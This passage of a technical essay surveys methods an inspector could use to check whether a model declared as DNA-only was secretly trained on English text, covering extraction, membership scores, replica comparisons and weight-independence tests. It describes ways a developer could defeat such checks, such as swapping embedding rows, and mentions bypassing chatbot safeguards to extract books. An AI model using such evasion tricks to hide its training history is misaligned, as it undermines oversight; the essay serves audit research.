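A token holds less English text in a model with a four-letter vocabulary. If the developer encoded each character of English as four DNA letters, a 50-token suffix holds only about 12 characters. A suffix of 50 ordinary English tokens holds about 200 characters, which would take 800 DNA letters to encode. To reproduce all 800 letters with the same q of 0.52%, the model would have to give each correct letter a probability of about 99.3%. An inspector should therefore set the suffix length in characters of text.

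The calculation also works for some models that do not generate text from left to right. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to diffusion language models, which fill in a sequence over several steps. For these models, q is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each correct token at the step where it fills in that token.

### What researchers have recovered

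The 2020 study of GPT-2 searched the model's own samples for memorised text instead of starting from known texts. Of the 1,800 suspicious samples the researchers checked, about 600 were memorised training text. An inspector who doesn't know which texts the developer used could take the same approach, but she would have to decode the output if the developer had disguised the text as DNA.

Later studies mostly start from known training texts, so researchers can measure how much of them can be extracted. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are part of the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the 2.8-billion-weight version of Pythia and 3.07% from the 12-billion-weight version. With as many attempts as necessary, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. Texts that occurred more often in the training data were easier to extract.

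#### Books

An average rate can hide large differences between texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured these differences for 200 books and 14 models. They chose half of the books at random and the other half by hand, including popular titles and books whose authors were suing Meta. For each book, they took a passage of 100 tokens, split it in half, calculated q for the second half, then moved ten characters forward and repeated the process. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. They counted the second half of a passage as extracted if q was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts.

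For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, about 0.6% of random passages from the book collection met that cutoff, but the extracted suffixes covered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book at the same cutoff. The next table shows the share of two books covered at stricter cutoffs. All three models had trained on a collection containing both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, q ≥ 1% | *Harry Potter*, q ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, q ≥ 1% |
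|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

These figures come from short passages, each prompted with a genuine prefix. Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and had it continue from its own output. The model generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, apart from the chapter headings, which their program inserted. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

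Cooper and colleagues then used extraction to test DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, whose developers had not disclosed whether they used the same book collection. All three models could reproduce distinctive passages from some of the books, and the researchers conclude that the developers very likely trained them on at least parts of those books.

#### Code and near-exact copies

Code models also memorise. In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023), Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen extracted 47% of a set of training samples from a code model with 16 billion weights. They had selected samples that were potentially extractable, so the share for ordinary code would be much lower. The models memorised a higher share of files containing mainly data than of regular code or documentation. Such files could be useful probes, since a long table of arbitrary values is hard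 to guess.

Requiring an exact match also undercounts what a model has memorised, because a page reproduced with one comma missing counts as a failure. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) introduces a search method that calculates a lower limit on the probability that a model will produce any close copy of a text. Counting close copies reveals substantially more memorisation than counting only exact ones, and the difference varies with model size and type of text.

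Researchers have also recovered long passages of books from commercial chatbots, sometimes after bypassing safeguards. An inspector who has the model's weights can compute token probabilities directly, so refusals are not much of an obstacle.

#### In court

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. OpenAI's models had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court found that the models contained the lyrics, because the reproduced text was too long and complex to be a coincidence. It also held that the memorised lyrics were themselves copies under copyright law.

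The reasoning about coincidence also applies to an inspector's case, but the legal question is different. A copyright court must decide whether a particular protected work is in the model or its output, while an inspector needs to find only some English that the declared data cannot explain. The US courts whose rulings Cooper and colleagues discuss had not accepted the argument that a model is a derivative work of the books it trained on. Their position would not matter under an agreement that covers only what data the developer used.

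### Could the model have guessed the text?

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo et al., 2025) distinguishes completion from extraction. A model *completes* a text if it produces the right suffix. A tester has *extracted* training data only if she can also prove that the text was in the training set. An inspector sees completions and has to infer from them whether the model was trained on the text.

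The inference is strong for long, unusual texts because they could continue in so many other ways. Cooper and colleagues checked this by running Llama 3.1 models on books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. In one novel, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, none of the roughly 62,000 suffixes had a probability as high as one in 10^15, while the cutoff for extraction was one in a thousand.

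They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. It could complete passages in only four places in a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These included quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had very likely learned from other sources.

Hayes and colleagues similarly compared the Enron emails with 10,000 emails from a spam collection that Pythia had not trained on. With 500,000 attempts per email, they would have a 90% chance of extracting 4.4% of the Enron emails but only 0.3% of the others. The two collections contain different kinds of email, so differences in style may explain part of the gap. The books published in 2025 are the better control, because such a large difference in probability would be hard to explain by style or date.

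#### Texts removed from training

Liu and colleagues tested the inference more directly. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token training texts that the models could complete when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those texts from the training data and retrained the models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted texts.

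Most of these completions have ordinary explanations. Some texts had near-duplicates that differed by a few words, so the exact-match filter had not removed them. Others survived in overlapping fragments. Some were easy to predict, such as a sequence of numbers the model could continue by counting. When Liu and colleagues also deleted approximate matches, the share of texts the models completed fell to about 1%.

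*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment on a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights. Before the deletion, many of the texts the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. Completing a licence header is weak evidence that a model was trained on a particular file, because thousands of files begin with the same header. But if a model is declared to be trained only on DNA, its completing even a standard licence would be surprising, unless the declared files contain that licence.

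Near-duplicates and fragments are a serious problem for someone who claims that a developer used her particular book, but a much smaller one for the inspector, who is looking for any undeclared English.

Liu and colleagues also produced completions deliberately. They fine-tuned a model on data constructed to contain no long word sequence from a target text, and the model learned to complete the target exactly. They did this for six texts. A cheating developer could use similar methods to hide text in the declared data, where a search for copies would not find it. An exact completion is therefore suspicious even if the inspector finds no matching text in the declared data, because the source could be a separate dataset or disguised material in the declared one.

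#### How long and how rare

The risk of a false alarm depends on the probability r that an honest model would produce the suffix in one attempt. If the inspector tries m suffixes and makes n attempts at each, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most m × n × r. Suppose she tries 27,000 passages a thousand times each, and r is below 10^-15, as it was for the new novel. That chance is then less than 3 in 100 million. So for a general model, a 50-token suffix of distinctive prose is long enough, unless it is a famous quotation or boilerplate.

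For a declared DNA model, a shorter match is enough. A 50-character English sentence takes 200 DNA letters in the encoding above. If an honest model gives each letter a probability of about 1/4, it will produce that sentence with a probability of about 10^-120. But r can be much higher in three cases:

- The declared data contains the words, for example in the header lines of its sequence files.
- The suffix repeats part of the prefix. A DNA model may have learned to continue repeats, because genomes are full of them.
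- The text has a very regular pattern. A row of hyphens becomes one four-letter unit repeated many times, which also occurs in real DNA.

The inspector can check for all three by running the same prefix and suffix through a reference model that she has trained on the declared data. If the suspect model gives the suffix a probability of 5% and the reference model gives it 10^-100, she has very strong evidence of undeclared text, but if both give it 5%, the match is not evidence of it. A small reference model may be enough, because the two probabilities should differ by many orders of magnitude. LiRA requires precise estimates because it relies on slight differences in loss.

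### Scoring partial matches

Models do not reproduce most training texts word for word, but they might still reproduce parts of them. Two recent methods use these partial matches to calculate a membership score.

#### N-gram coverage

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, 2025) give the model the first half of a text and sample 50 or 100 continuations. A continuation's *coverage* is the share of the real second half made up of word sequences that also appear in the continuation, counting only sequences of at least a minimum length. The text's score is the highest coverage among the samples.

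Suppose the real suffix is "the keeper lit the lamp at dusk every evening" and the model writes "the keeper lit a lamp at dusk". If a match must be at least three words long, "the keeper lit" and "lamp at dusk" both count. Together they make up six of the suffix's nine words, so the coverage is 67%.

The method needs no token probabilities, so an outsider can use it on commercial models. It had an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4 on a set of Wikipedia articles, with members from before 2017 and non-members from after March 2024. But a blind classifier can succeed on this kind of split by date. When Hallinan and colleagues instead compared old and new versions of the same articles, the AUC for GPT-4 fell to 0.57.

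They also ran the method on Pythia with members and non-members from the Pile's own training and test portions. The AUC was 0.53 or 0.54 at every model size, about as weak as plain loss. On OLMo models it was between 0.52 and 0.54.

The results for fine-tuned models look better, with AUCs from 0.72 to 0.85. But the members came from instruction datasets the developers had selected for training, and the non-members came from datasets they had rejected. Differences between those datasets could explain much of the success. An inspector who can see token probabilities has little reason to prefer n-gram coverage.

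#### Active reconstruction

Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, try to bring out memories that ordinary sampling does not reach. They train a copy of the suspect model further with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model generates outputs and the training program makes the highly rated ones more likely. The procedure has four steps:

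1. The tester gives the model the prefixes of all candidate texts and samples continuations.
2. She compares each continuation with the real suffix and with seven suffixes from other candidates. The best match sets the reward.
3. She updates the weights to make highly rewarded continuations more likely, and repeats the first two steps.
4. After the training, she samples again and scores each text by how closely the new continuations match its real suffix.

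The seven wrong suffixes are meant to limit how much the model can learn about the right one from the rewards. The premise is that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do, so texts from the original training should become easier to reconstruct than new ones. A second version also uses a membership score such as Min-K% to set how much the real suffix counts.

The second version had an AUC of 0.92 on scientific papers from OLMo 3's training data, compared with 0.82 for sampling without further training. It reached 0.86 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. But in both tests the non-members were newer than the members, so these results do not show how well the method detects training.

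The best control is a set of olympiad problems that Yin and colleagues divided at random. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on one part and used the other as non-members. Active reconstruction, which requires extra training, had an AUC of 0.705, about the same as the 0.703 from an older, simpler comparison with a reference model. Active reconstruction did better when the model had been fine-tuned on paraphrased problems, where its first version had an AUC of 0.69 and the reference comparison had 0.60. Each run tested only 32 members and 32 non-members, so a single run's AUC has a standard error of about 0.07. Yin and colleagues averaged over several runs, but the lead on paraphrases still needs a larger test.

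Their highest result, an AUC of about 0.98, concerns *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. The members were one AI model's written solutions, and the non-members were a different model's solutions to the same problems. A model trained on the first model's solutions will tend to write in that style, even on problems that weren't in its training data. The test may therefore identify which model's style it learned rather than which solutions it was trained on.

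Active reconstruction is also difficult with a declared DNA model because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces. If none of the early continuations resemble English, there is nothing to reward. If the model does begin to write English, the inspector has to rule out that her rewards taught it to. She could run the same procedure on her reference model and compare the results. Nobody has published such an experiment on a narrow model.

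### When nothing comes out

Extraction can recover nothing from a model even when the developer trained it on the text. Pythia was trained on *Harry Potter*, but Cooper and colleagues could extract less than half a per cent of it at a cutoff of 1%. For most of their 200 books, they could extract little or nothing from most of the models. An inspector who tested Pythia on a handful of novels would probably have found no sign that it had been trained on any books.

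Longer prefixes sometimes help. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. For other books the gains were small, and many passages could not be extracted at any prefix length they tried.

Testing more passages also helps, but only if enough of them are members. Suppose 0.6% of the undeclared text is extractable, as for random book passages in Llama 3.1 70B, and passages are independent. The chance that none of N member passages is extractable is 0.994^N, which falls to 5% at about 500 passages. If the developer trained on one in a thousand of the web pages in an archive, the inspector would have to test about 500,000 randomly chosen pages to include 500 members.

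The rate of 0.6% may be far too high for the hypothetical DNA model, which has a tenth as many weights and may have been trained on each English page only once. Narrow models can memorise, since researchers have recovered planted strings from genomic models. But those results don't show how much of an ordinary web page a model could still reproduce after training on hundreds of billions of DNA letters. If the rate is one passage in a million, the inspector would need about 3 million member passages for the same 95% chance of finding one. The undeclared English totals 750 million tokens, which is only 7.5 million separate passages of 100 tokens.

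## Tests for a kind of text rather than particular texts

A model trained on two million web pages learns English spelling, grammar and common phrases, because nearly every page contains them, but it retains little detail from any one page. Membership scores and extraction depend on those details, but the inspector only has to show that the model learned what the pages have in common.

Testing for a kind of text removes several of the tester's difficulties. She doesn't need the developer's texts, because she can use this morning's news or write the test passages herself. She also doesn't need held-out texts that match the suspect ones, because she wants to measure the difference between English and DNA. A model trained only on DNA should predict English very badly, so a model that predicts English well must have learned it somewhere.

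### Loss per byte against replicas

The test has four steps:

1. The inspector collects samples of several kinds of text that the declared data lacks, such as news, fiction and Python code.
2. She trains *replicas*, which are reference models that follow the declared recipe on exactly the declared data. They differ from each other only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.
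3. She measures the loss of the suspect model and of every replica in bits per byte, meaning the total surprise at a sample divided by its length in bytes.
4. She checks whether the suspect model's loss is lower than the replicas' losses by more than chance would explain.

The replicas let the inspector calculate a false positive rate, which Zhang and colleagues found missing from membership tests on general models. If the developer is honest, the suspect model and the k replicas all come from the same process, so the suspect model has a 1/(k + 1) chance of having the lowest loss. With 19 replicas this is 5%, whatever the shape of the distribution of losses. To get a rate that low with fewer replicas, the inspector has to assume a shape, such as a bell curve.

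Researchers have trained reference models to infer properties of a training set, and others have measured how well models predict kinds of data they never saw. Combining these methods to test whether a model declared to be narrow was trained on English extrapolates from those results, and there seems to be no published trial of the combined test on a DNA model.

#### A worked example

Suppose the model's vocabulary consists of the 256 possible bytes. Guessing uniformly then costs log₂ 256 = 8 bits per byte on any file. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, provide some further reference points. They trained small byte-level models and measured how far the models could compress a gigabyte of Reddit posts. Converted to bits per byte, with a rough estimate for character frequencies added, the scale looks like this:

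| Predictor | Bits per byte on English |
|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 8 |
| Character frequencies only | about 4.5 |
| gzip, a standard compression program | 3.2 |
| LZMA2, a stronger one | 2.3 |
| Best small model trained on text | 1.7 |

The last figure includes the space needed to store the model, so the model's loss was slightly lower.

A model trained only on DNA will probably predict ordinary text much worse than uniform guessing would, because it has learned that the next byte is almost always A, C, G or T. If it divides a total probability of one in a million evenly among the other 252 byte values, each of them takes log₂(252,000,000), or about 28 bits, to encode, compared with 8 bits under uniform guessing.

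Suppose four replicas have losses of 24.1, 26.3, 27.0 and 28.6 bits per byte on the inspector's news articles, and the suspect model has a loss of 1.9. The replicas' mean is 26.5 and their standard deviation is 1.87, so the suspect model is 13 standard deviations below the mean. A test based on rank alone gives a p-value of 1/5. If the losses follow a bell curve, a t-test that allows for the small number of replicas gives a p-value of about 0.0007. Even this understates the evidence, because no choice of random seed would enable a model trained only on DNA to predict English spelling. The remaining innocent explanations are mistakes in the comparison. For example, the developer may have kept English header lines in the DNA files that the inspector stripped out.

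Small amounts of English should also be detectable, as long as the developer mixed them in throughout training. A model needs very little text to learn that "e" is a common byte, and learning this removes most of the 28 bits.

#### How well models predict kinds of data they never saw

Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained models with up to about 20 million weights on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or a mixture of these. Models trained without text could not compress text better than standard compression programs. Models trained on 33 gigabytes of text alone compressed text better than models trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text plus as much of another kind of data. The models' ability to compress text therefore came from training on text.

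The results for mixtures are encouraging for the inspector. Replacing half or two thirds of the text with other data made the models only slightly worse at predicting text, so the other data did not cancel the text's effect. But the text made up at least a third of every mixture, and the hypothetical developer used only one per cent.

The same results are a reason to be wary of small replicas. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues contrast their findings with an earlier study, in which language models with billions of weights, trained only on text, compressed images and audio better than purpose-built programs, not counting the size of the model itself. Large models may be able to apply what they learn from one kind of data to another in ways that small ones cannot. If the inspector compares a suspect model of 7 billion weights with replicas of 20 million, some of the gap in their losses on English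 could come from size. She should train replicas of several sizes, check whether their losses on English fall as they grow, and rely on the test only if the suspect model's loss is far below that trend.

### Property inference

The closest published method to this test is *property inference*, in which somebody with access to a model infers a fact about its training set as a whole. *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013), an early example, describes successful attacks on an internet traffic classifier and on speech recognition software. In these attacks, a second classifier, called a meta-classifier, takes a trained model as input and outputs a property of its training set.

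To build a meta-classifier, the tester assembles training sets with and without the property, trains many models (*shadow models*) on each kind, and trains the meta-classifier to tell the two groups of models apart. She then applies it to the suspect model. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) defines the general problem as telling possible training distributions apart. In its formal game, two public functions each transform a common distribution, a trainer draws data from one of the results, and the tester has to say which. For the inspector, one function would return the declared DNA and the other DNA mixed with undeclared text.

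Suri and Evans remark that such leaks are hard to distinguish from the purpose of machine learning, which is to produce models that capture the statistics of their data. This is a problem for privacy but helps the inspector, because a developer who wants a model to be good at English can't easily train away the evidence of that ability.

The inspector's case differs because she doesn't know what the developer might have added, and a meta-classifier needs examples of both hypotheses. If she trains shadow models on DNA plus Wikipedia, the meta-classifier may learn to recognise Wikipedia and miss Python. She can avoid this by comparing the suspect model only with replicas, just as LiRA can be run without the IN models. She can still use shadow models with added text to measure how much text the test would miss.

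#### Estimating the share from samples

Some methods for language models estimate how common a property is in the training set. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), the tester fine-tunes shadow models on datasets with different shares of the property, records how often certain words appear in their output, and fits a function that predicts the share from those frequencies. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) also describes a simpler attack without shadow models. The tester generates samples from the model, labels each one as having the property or not, and uses the share that have it as the estimate.

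An inspector can use the simple attack by letting the model write and looking for anything that isn't DNA. If 1% of the training sequences were English and the model reproduces that share when it starts from an empty prompt, there is about a 5% chance (0.99^300) that 300 samples contain no English. But both papers concern fine-tuned models, and a little further training on DNA alone could teach a model not to start writing English unprompted. The title of the 2026 paper suggests that later training can act as a defence.

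### When the vocabulary has no letters

If a model's vocabulary contains only A, C, G and T, it cannot take an English sentence as input, so an inspector cannot run the test directly. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they compared DNA models with language models in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*. They decided against translating language tasks into DNA letters because the DNA model would have to work with an unnatural representation. A poor score on translated English would also be ambiguous to an inspector, because the developer may have encoded English differently.

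She can at least try the obvious encodings. With two bits per DNA letter, there are 24 ways to assign the four letters to the four pairs of bits. Uniform guessing again scores 8 bits per byte. A model trained only on the declared text may do better than that on encoded English. If A, C, G and T stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11, every lower-case letter in ASCII starts with CG or CT, and a model that is good at continuing repeats could pick up this pattern. The replicas' scores show how much better than uniform guessing a model can do without training on undeclared text.

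A developer could also shuffle the 256 byte values with a secret table before encoding them. There are about 10^507 such tables, too many for the inspector to try, but she can look for side effects, such as samples in which every fourth letter follows a pattern that real DNA lacks. Stronger disguises, such as encryption, make the text harder to learn from because they remove the patterns a model learns. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues cite a finding that training can fail badly even on text compressed by a strong neural compressor.

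#### What the vocabulary itself reveals

Many models have a vocabulary built by *byte-pair encoding*, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The list of merges therefore shows which pairs were frequent in the data used to build the vocabulary. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this list to estimate the mix of languages and code in that data, and recovers known mixtures precisely in controlled experiments. It estimates that about 60% of the data used to build GPT-3.5's vocabulary was code.

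If the merge list of a supposed DNA model includes "th" and "ing", somebody built the vocabulary from English text. The model itself may not have been trained on English, since developers often reuse vocabularies from other models. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found many tokens that were in models' vocabularies but rarely appeared in their training data, including fragments of usernames that GPT-J and Phi-2 inherited from GPT-2.

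Their method of finding such tokens could help the inspector directly. A model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for every token. During training, the output rows of tokens that never occur drift in a similar direction as the model learns to give them low probabilities. In models with separate input rows, the rows of unused tokens stay small or shrink towards zero. These signs tracked how often each token had occurred in the training data of an OLMo model, whose data is public, over ten orders of magnitude.

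Eleven byte values, from 245 to 255, never occur in UTF-8 text, so they serve as known unused tokens. If a byte-level model was trained only on DNA, its row for "e" should look as unused as its row for byte 255. If the row for "e" looks like that of a common token, the letter appeared many times in the training data. Applying the method to DNA models is an extrapolation, and the inspector should again compare the result with replicas, especially if the declared files contain English headers.

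A developer with the weights can defeat both this check and the loss test. Before handing over the model, he copies the row for byte 255 over the rows for all the letters and keeps the originals. The model then appears not to have learned English but predicts DNA as well as before, and he can restore its ability to predict English by putting the original rows back. To guard against this, the inspector could give the suspect model and the replicas fresh rows for the letters, train them all briefly on the same English text, and compare how fast they learn. Nobody seems to have measured how reliable that would be.

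### When the declared data contains English

Declared data can contain much more English than the header lines of sequence files do. A developer of a protein model may declare a set of research abstracts along with the sequences, and code is full of comments. The replicas learn this English too, so the test allows for it. But the extra English narrows the gap between a model trained only on the declared data and one also trained on undeclared text, and it makes the choice of test texts more important.

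Suppose a developer declares protein sequences and biomedical abstracts, and the inspector gets these invented results, in bits per byte:

| Test text | Replicas | Suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| News articles | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Python code | 4.6 | 1.5 |

The suspect model's results on the abstracts look consistent with its declared training data. The Python result is the strongest evidence of undeclared text, because a model learns almost nothing about Python from abstracts. The inspector should test the kinds of text furthest from the declared English: dialogue, recipes, other languages and code. For a declared code model, she could use fiction, since code comments contain plenty of English but few stories.

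The replicas also learn anything that the developer has hidden inside the declared files. If he encodes a million web pages as DNA and lists them as sequences from an obscure bacterium, the replicas train on them too, so the suspect model looks normal by comparison. The test only covers text outside the declared data, so the inspector has to examine the data itself to find text hidden there.

### Learning from the prompt

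A model can also pick up a pattern from its input and use it a few lines later, with no change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. Because of it, a model trained only on DNA may predict the end of a long English article better than the beginning.

DNA models do have this ability. Breslow and colleagues tested Evo 2, a family of genome models with up to 40 billion weights, on hidden rules that turn one string of eight bits into another. They gave the models examples of each rule, written in DNA letters. Accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of the number of examples, but with only one example, Evo 2 did far worse than always guessing the most common answer. The training data need not come from nature. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) reports that models trained on the output of random computations learn in context across a variety of datasets.

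The inspector can limit the effect by using short passages and clearing the input between them. For example, if a 100-byte passage contains 25 different characters, and a byte-level model trained only on declared text has a loss of 28 bits on each character's first appearance and none afterwards, its average loss is still 25 × 28/100 = 7 bits per byte. The real figure could be lower if the model learns to assign more probability to unlikely bytes in general, but the replicas can learn this too, so their losses will show the same effect.

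Even on short English passages, a model trained on undeclared English has only slightly higher loss if it gives English a low prior probability. If that probability is 1 in 100, the total loss on a passage rises by log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Over 100 bytes, this adds 0.07 bits per byte.

### Text overwritten by later training

A developer may train on text first and on DNA afterwards. Every step of the second stage trains the model to predict only A, C, G and T, with no reward for predicting English. Its loss on English will rise, perhaps to the level of the replicas, even if the inner layers still contain much of what they learned from text. In a model with separate input rows, the usual practice of shrinking all weights slightly at every step would also shrink the rows for letters that no longer appear.

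A normal loss on English is therefore weak evidence that the developer never trained on any. Testing early checkpoints works only if the developer provides some from the text stage. The relearning comparison might also help, since a network once trained on English may relearn it faster than a replica learns it. That advantage will be smaller if there was less text or the DNA stage lasted longer.

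### CoDeC

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes CoDeC, a method that tests whether a model predicts a text better when the prompt includes an example from the same source. If the model has never seen the source, the example shows it the format and vocabulary, and its predictions usually improve. If it has trained on the source, the example adds no new information and may disrupt what it has memorised.

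For each text x in a dataset of N texts, the tester measures the average log-probability per token twice, once for x alone and once with another text from the dataset in front of it. Let Δ(x) be the second value minus the first. The score is the share of texts for which the example made things worse:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta(x_i) < 0].$$

If putting another recipe before each of 1,000 recipes lowers the model's confidence in 870 of them, the score is 87%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most datasets that a model was not trained on score below 20%, though some reach 60%.

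Across 13 models with known training data, the score separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for the zlib ratio and 75.7% for plain loss. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned models on a chosen dataset, that dataset's score rose above 90% each time. Training on one part of a benchmark also raised the score of the unseen part, and training on altered copies raised the score of the originals. They warn that a high score does not prove that a developer used a particular dataset, because training on closely related data also raises the score.

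Zarzecki and colleagues also found this when they retested CoDeC. On four Pythia models and four subsets of the Pile, it flagged all 16 training portions and all 16 held-out portions. Over the whole study, 71 of 144 verdicts were correct, counting inconclusive results as errors. On OLMo 2, material from the initial training tended to score highest and benchmarks used only for evaluation lowest, but the groups overlapped, and scores fell as models got larger.

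Most of the Pythia errors would not matter to the inspector, since a model that trained on half of Hacker News did train on that kind of text. A low score is more misleading. Pythia trained on an enormous amount of English, yet it scores low on English datasets it has not seen, such as the GSM8K school problems, because CoDeC detects familiarity with a particular source rather than with the language.

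CoDeC's behaviour on DNA models is also hard to predict. It normally uses one example, and Evo 2 learned almost nothing from one. An English example may be little more than noise to a DNA model trained only on its declared data, which could push the score towards 50% or higher. Zawalski and colleagues advise comparing scores between models on the same dataset, and the inspector would naturally use replicas again for this. CoDeC is most useful when the declared data contains English, because it may then point to the undeclared source.

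### Working backwards from the weights

An inspector with a model's weights might use them to look for a substitute for its training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests one way to do this. The method uses gradients to select documents from a large public collection that best match the change in the model's weights during fine-tuning. The researchers then train a new model on the selected documents to see how close it comes to the original.

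When sorting news articles by topic, a model trained on randomly chosen documents reached 65% accuracy and a model trained on the selected ones reached 80%, compared with a benchmark of 88%. In a second experiment, on web documents, selection lowered the loss from about 1.7 to 1.2 bits per token, compared with 1.0 for the expert model.

The method finds useful documents, which need not be the ones the developer used. It returns the best matches from any collection, even if the model was trained only on declared data. It also needs the earlier weights. The inspector could apply it to two checkpoints and search a collection of DNA and web pages. If web pages match the change between the checkpoints much better than they match the corresponding change in a replica, she has a lead to follow up with other tests.

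Some researchers have asked a language model to read the weights. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (November 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small models, one trained on Python, one on romanised Japanese and one on English, and asked for the training language. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts, so only the five on the English model were right. Kundu reports that the original study got six correct answers out of six from GPT-6 Astra on similar models, but without controls for guessing. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) finds the same weakness in Claude with image classifiers, where it often named a more famous dataset than the real one.

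Claude estimated from the weights that the Python model distinguished 75 to 100 characters and the other two models 26 to 38. This was a relevant clue, but Claude didn't draw the right conclusion from it. A DNA model should distinguish about four. An inspector could calculate the number of characters a model distinguishes herself and compare it with replicas, which would be more reliable than asking a chatbot.

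### Text inherited through the starting weights

A developer can benefit from training on English without doing any himself. He downloads a language model that somebody else trained on web text, replaces its vocabulary with the four DNA letters, and continues training only on DNA. His declaration would be false if it covered the model's whole history, but the loss test could miss the earlier training because the new vocabulary can't encode English.

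Two networks that share an ancestor have similarities that independently trained networks lack. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a test for them. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. The tester simulates copies of each model that would have been equally likely under that hypothesis, then checks whether the originals are more alike than the copies.

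One way to make a copy is to shuffle a network's hidden units along with their connections. This leaves the network's predictions unchanged, and in a network trained from its own random start, any order of the units was equally likely. If each unit in one model resembles the unit in the same position in the other, shuffling destroys the match. If the two models are more alike in their original order than they are after any of 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100.

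These p-values are exact whatever data the two models trained on, provided the method's assumptions about architecture and training hold, so the tests suit a comparison between a DNA model and a language model. Among 210 pairs of public models, the tests correctly identified every pair that was not independent, and they still worked when one model had been fine-tuned for a long time. A second test, which matches the activity of hidden units, still works despite attempts to disguise the weights or changes of architecture. It can also identify which parts of a model are related, which matters if the developer copied only some layers. These results are for language models, though, and training on hundreds of billions of DNA letters may make a relationship harder to detect than the fine-tuning in those pairs did.

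The inspector needs the suspected ancestor for this comparison. She can test public models one by one, using a stricter cutoff to account for the number of tests. For 500 candidates and an overall false positive rate of 1%, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.00002, which requires about 50,000 shuffled copies if she relies on ranks. This search will miss any private model that the developer trained earlier.

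She can also test the developer's account of how training began. If the training code and random seed determine the starting weights, she can regenerate those weights and check whether the finished model descends from them. If she finds no sign of descent, the developer may have started from other weights. Signs of descent make it less likely that he started from another model, but he could still have trained the regenerated weights on text before training on DNA.

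## Theory and experiments on small and domain-specific models

Nearly all the results so far come from models trained on English from the start. Training text might be easier to detect in a narrow model, because its developer often has less data and goes over it more times. Hayes and colleagues found that repeated passes make single texts much easier to identify. But undeclared text might also be harder to detect, because the model's weights must also fit a huge amount of DNA.

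### How many bits a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation in bits. (Morris also led the study of approximating training data from weights.) A model that gives a text the probability p can compress it to −log₂ p bits. Let M be the model under test and R a reference model that has learned the general patterns of the same kind of data from a much larger collection. The amount that M has memorised about a text x is the number of bits it saves compared with R:

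$$\text{mem}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \log_2\frac{p_M(x)}{p_R(x)}\right).$$

If R encodes a passage in 240 bits and M encodes it in 225, M has memorised 15 bits of it. If M uses more than 240, the amount is zero. The comparison with R removes whatever any good model of English could predict, such as the end of a common phrase.

A model's *capacity* is the most information it can memorise from any dataset. To measure it, Morris and colleagues trained small models, with about 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random tokens. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can lower its loss only by memorising. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each token carries 11 bits, and a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704. The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights stored 25 million bits,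 or about 36,000 random sequences. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight. These figures are lower bounds, since models trained with a better method might memorise more.

The total also levelled off near the capacity on web text. With more training text, the same number of bits is spread across more passages, so each passage gets fewer.

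#### A law for membership inference

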